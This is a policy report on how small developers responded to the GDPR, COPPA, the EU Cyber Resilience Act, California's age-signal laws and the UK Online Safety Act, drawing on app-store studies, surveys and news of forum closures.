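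Measuring compliance should be easier for public AI tools than for any of these hobbies. Hugging Face has a complete list of its public Spaces, so researchers would not have to guess the total. They could draw a random sample, discard the Spaces that do not generate images, and test the rest for watermarks. If 1,000 image generators remained, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate for such Spaces. However, some of their owners would be exempt, and the tests could miss some watermarks.

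## How have small software makers responded to privacy, security and child-safety laws?

After the EU's data protection law took effect, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared, but Google may have removed many of them. Makers of popular children's apps in the United States mostly stayed in the store and sent out children's data without parental consent, often through third-party advertising code. Open-source volunteers had organised groups to speak for them, and EU and California lawmakers voted to exclude most of them from two new laws.

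### Apps that disappeared around the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, even a lone app developer in another country. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied its effect on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. With no catalogue of the store available, they built one by following its "similar apps" suggestions until the only apps left to add were new releases. They then checked which of 4.1 million apps were available each quarter from 2016 to 2019.

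Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps a quarter left the Google Play store. In the second quarter of 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, 600,000 did. The number of new apps also fell by 47.2% after that.

Some details suggest that the GDPR caused these apps to leave. Of the apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The apps that left had received few updates and accounted for only about 3.3% of all use. Developers would be unlikely to pay a lawyer to check an app that they had neglected and few people used.

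In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that Google caused much of the fall by removing outdated and low-quality apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, and about half a million more by the end of April. It is unlikely that so many developers withdrew their apps on the same day. Apple's store had about as many apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first, although the GDPR applied there too.

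One of their explanations for many of the missing apps, a Google rule against apps built for old versions of Android, is weak. The rule applied to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November, but not to existing apps that received no updates. Google's separate removal of apps that broke its privacy and quality rules is a more plausible cause.

Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps that the GDPR had not affected. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India, the share was between 37.7% and 50%. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but a sceptic could equally conclude that something other than the GDPR was the main cause.

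The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because it also happened on Apple's store. But the fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app boom was ending.

The best evidence that the GDPR led some developers to drop apps is the team's October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business completely, so it may understate withdrawals. It may also overstate the law's effect, because developers can easily blame a law for dropping an app that was failing anyway.

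These figures measure withdrawal, not compliance. Among apps released after the law, about 44% asked for a sensitive permission, down from roughly 50% before. Asking can be legal if the user agrees, so this does not show how many developers obeyed the law either.

### Children's apps that stayed and broke the rules

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android. They ran each app on a modified phone, where a program tapped the screen at random while the phone recorded what data the app read and where the app sent it.

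Reyes and colleagues tested the apps with random tapping, which can't supply a parent's verifiable consent. An app that sent out personal data during the test would presumably also do so when a six-year-old was using it. According to lecture slides on the study, 73% of the apps transmitted sensitive data and none obtained verifiable consent.

COPPA allows some uses of data without consent, so not all of this was illegal. The researchers concluded that about 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA, and they stressed that only a regulator could decide whether an app had broken the law. Worse behaviour, such as sharing the phone's location, was less common. Of 706 apps with permission to read the location, 184 shared it.

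The main cause was third-party code. Developers often add a ready-made package to show advertisements or count users. Many of these packages have a setting that turns off tracking for children, but most apps did not use these settings properly. The German website owners with faulty Google Analytics settings had much the same problem, and so do developers who load an image model without its watermarking tool.

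Google required developers in its family apps programme to confirm that they complied with COPPA, but Reyes and colleagues saw little or no sign that Google enforced this. Thousands of developers had promised to comply, and more than half may have broken that promise. Model hosts that plan to rely on uploaders' promises could face the same problem.

The 57% comes from a sample of popular apps, including some from large companies, so it does not measure how often small developers comply. Less popular apps could do worse, because their makers have less legal help, or better, because their makers may not bother with advertising. The figure is also old. A 2022 analysis by the company Pixalate, published by *The Washington Post*, found that more than two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular iPhone apps likely to be used by children sent personal information to the advertising industry. Pixalate sells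 services for detecting such problems and used a different method, so the two results do not show a trend.

Regulators did act against a few small companies. In September 2018, New Mexico sued Tiny Lab Productions, a Lithuanian maker of children's games, and several companies whose advertising code it used. In 2020, the app maker HyperBeard settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission. The penalty was $4 million, but HyperBeard had to pay only $150,000 because it could not afford the rest, an example of the judgment-proof problem.

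Suing the advertising companies was a sensible response to that problem because they had more money than Tiny Lab and could correct thousands of apps with one change to their code.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Open-source developers had more influence over the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software. Thirteen open-source organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation and Linux Foundation Europe, wrote to EU lawmakers about the draft in April 2023. According to ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?*, they feared that rules making developers liable for security flaws would have a "chilling effect". A committee of the European Parliament still backed the draft by 61 votes to 1 that summer.

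Negotiators changed the text before the end of the year. The original proposal had already excluded non-commercial open-source software, but it described commercial activity so broadly that charging for technical support could have counted. The protest probably helped make the existing exclusion clearer and wider.

The final Act also created the role of "open-source software steward", an organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use, such as a foundation that maintains a widely used web server. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and report certain security problems, but nobody can fine them for breaking the Act. An individual can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations. A volunteer who gives code away with no business behind it generally has no duties under the Act, but an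 individual who sells a product can count as a manufacturer and have all of a manufacturer's duties.

Most of the burden falls on the manufacturers who put open-source code into their products. They must check the components they use and tell the maintainers about any flaws. This is more than an exemption, because it requires those who earn money from the product to do the security work. AI lawmakers could take a similar approach to businesses that build products on a volunteer's model.

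The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) entered into force in December 2024, but many developers still seem unaware of it. The Linux Foundation surveyed 685 people in January 2025 and 843 in January 2026. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 62% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act in the first survey and 66% in the second. The increase is small enough to be chance, and the second survey reached more people outside the Foundation's usual audience. But the surveys show no sign that awareness improved after a year of guides and training courses.

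Ignorance of the Act is probably more common than the survey shows. The Foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, and people who ignore open-source news are unlikely to have answered. Even among respondents who knew something about the Act, 41% had not worked out whether it applied to their organisation, and only 34% gave the correct year for full compliance.

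The survey included 109 non-commercial developers, on whom the Act imposes few duties. Of these, 61% were unsure whether it affected them and 13% thought it applied to their contributions. Some were presumably worried about duties they did not have. Still, 58% planned to keep contributing as usual, and 59% said clear information would reassure them.

Only 28 stewards answered, so their results are little more than anecdotes. Of these, 61% had a security policy for handling reported problems, and half named money as one of their greatest needs. Lawson also reports automated checks of 12,863 important open-source projects, where the average score for having a security policy was 31%. The low score suggests that security policies are still far from routine. It does not show that these projects will break the law, because many of them have no steward and are not required to have a policy.

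### Reports of security flaws since September 2026

The first major duty began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

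The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a website for these reports on the same day. A manufacturer must choose the correct national response team, usually the one in the country of its main EU office, and may have to file again if it chooses the wrong one. The site opened only in English, with no way to submit reports automatically, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). These are minor problems for a company with a security department, but a two-person firm could easily lose several of its first 24 hours to them.

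The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027, when the main security requirements also start to apply.

ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. That number alone would not give a compliance rate, since most manufacturers will have no exploited flaw to report in a given month. Researchers could take a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, pick out those in products sold in the EU, and ask the authorities how many of the manufacturers reported them. This would miss flaws that only the manufacturer knew about.

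It is therefore too early to say how small firms are responding. In the Linux Foundation's January survey, only 41% of manufacturers of all sizes expected to comply fully by the December 2027 deadline, and 39% did not know when they would comply fully.

### California's age signal and the Linux volunteers

Lawmakers wrote California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) with large companies in mind. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account. The operating system then sends apps the user's age group, one of four, without revealing the user's identity. Google and Meta supported the bill, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*.

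Apple and Microsoft can add a question about age to their existing account systems, but many versions of Linux are made by small teams of volunteers and have no central accounts. Slater explains that the law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code that someone else included in an operating system. The maximum penalty was $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so the volunteers behind a free system with 1,000 young users in California could in theory owe $2.5 million for negligence.

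Small projects reacted in different ways in early 2026:

- *Exclusion.* MidnightBSD, a small desktop system, changed its terms so that Californians would no longer have permission to use it from January 2027. The maker of DB48X, software for pocket calculators, posted a similar notice.
- *Refusal.* GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system for phones, announced that it would never require users to give personal information, even if this meant that companies could not sell its phones in some places.
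- *Preparation.* Developers of systemd, a component of most Linux systems, added an optional field for a user's date of birth, which others could use to build an age signal.

A notice like MidnightBSD's may reduce the legal risk, but it can't stop a Californian from downloading the files. It also means the project's licence no longer meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because it excludes people by location. DB48X's notice was partly a joke about the law, since hardly anyone worries about children using a calculator, but it also made the point that the definition of an operating system was too broad.

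Most of the argument took place in the legislature. In February 2026, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote the original law, introduced AB 1856 to amend it. CyberInsider (2026) reports that she was responding to concerns from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The amended bill excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. It also clarifies that the law does not apply to mere software components.

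In May, EFF warned that the bill containing the exemption would also make web browsers and websites ask for users' ages. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0 on 26 August, and the Assembly approved it 69 to 0 the next day.

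The bill then went to Newsom and would become law unless he vetoed it by 30 September. A veto would leave the original duties in place, so a volunteer who distributes an operating system should confirm the outcome before January.

AB 1856's exemption depends on the software's licence, which is easier to check than the Cyber Resilience Act's test of whether a person supplies software commercially. That test can be difficult to apply to a hobbyist who takes donations. But the Californian exemption also covers large companies that sell support for openly licensed systems, even though they could afford to build an age signal. To protect only volunteers, lawmakers would need to add a size limit.

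The projects that threatened to refuse never had to decide whether to break the law. If the exemption is in force, they can comply without changing anything, so their statements are not evidence of how many would have disobeyed.

### Small forums under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act has no exemption for small forums. Almost any website where people in the UK can see each other's posts must assess the risk of illegal content, record the result and take suitable precautions. These duties began on 17 March 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, estimated that the Act would cover more than 100,000 services. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

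The best-known reaction came from Dee Kitchen, who ran the London cycling forum LFGSS and hosted about 300 other small communities. Three months before the deadline, Kitchen announced that all of them would close because the legal risk was too great for one person running them without a company. A group of users later took over LFGSS and kept it open. The Hamster Forum closed and directed its members to Instagram.

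Other sites planned to block British visitors instead. Lobsters, an American discussion site for programmers, announced a block but then dropped the plan, while Civitai went ahead with its block.

Early announcements are a poor guide to how many forums closed for good, as LFGSS and Lobsters show. Campaigners have collected lists of closures and blocks, but there seems to be no official count. The lists also leave out forums that shut quietly and owners who carried on without reading about the law. Even 500 closures would be only 0.5% of the services Ofcom expected the Act to cover, though they would still be a loss to the people who used those forums.

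Ofcom told small, low-risk sites that their duties would be manageable and published a free tool to help with the paperwork. It focused its early investigations on sites with more serious risks, such as pornography, file sharing and suicide discussion. In October 2025, it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not responding to requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Several small file-sharing sites blocked British visitors after Ofcom began looking into them.

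There is no well-known case of an ordinary hobby forum being fined. Kitchen may therefore have overestimated the chance of punishment, but someone who could lose their savings may reasonably close a site rather than take the risk. The owners of 4chan were not worried about a British fine.

### Which patterns hold across these laws?

| Law | Awareness before the deadline | Withdrawal by small makers | Exemption |
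|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | High, but many lacked details | Some, though Google's own removals distort the count | No general exemption |
| COPPA | Not measured | Not measured; many apps stayed and sent data | None for small apps |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Low | No clear sign yet | Non-commercial software; no fines for stewards |
| AB 1043 | High among well-known Linux projects | A few threats | Passed by the legislature in August 2026 |
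| Online Safety Act | High among some forum owners | Some closures and blocks; no full count | None for size alone |

Small developers sometimes hear about a law before its deadline. Janßen and colleagues found that Google searches and developers' online comments about the GDPR jumped as the deadline approached, and Linux volunteers were arguing about AB 1043 many months before it was due to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act, however, fits the pattern of small developers hearing about a law only after the deadline.

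More often, developers had heard of a law but did not know what it required of them. In the German survey, 36% of app developers said that not knowing the GDPR's details was a difficulty. Most of the non-commercial developers in the Linux Foundation's survey were unsure whether the Cyber Resilience Act affected them, and this group mostly asked for examples of when the law does and does not apply. Contributors to Linux could not tell whether AB 1043 made them responsible for a whole operating system.

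The claim that the smallest makers leave is partly true. Little-used apps were the most likely to disappear from Google Play, and some hobby forums closed. But an app with few users can belong to a large company, and a tiny project can matter a great deal to the person who runs it. Developers of children's apps with advertising had a reason to stay, since leaving would have ended their income, and most parents could not see the data the apps sent out. Owners are more likely to withdraw when they earn nothing, have lost interest or fear a penalty far out of proportion to the project.

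Established organisations won exemptions from the Cyber Resilience Act and, if Newsom did not veto AB 1856, from California's age rules. In both cases they found a specific mistake in the text and proposed a correction. Britain's hamster owners had no organisation like the Eclipse Foundation, and neither did most hobbyists who run image generators in California. The California legislature removed the million-user threshold from the AI Transparency Act in the same session in which it passed AB 1856.

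An exemption also does little to reassure developers who don't know about it. In the Linux Foundation's second survey, conducted more than two years after negotiators had agreed to protect non-commercial developers from the Cyber Resilience Act, only about a quarter of those developers were confident that the Act did not apply to them.
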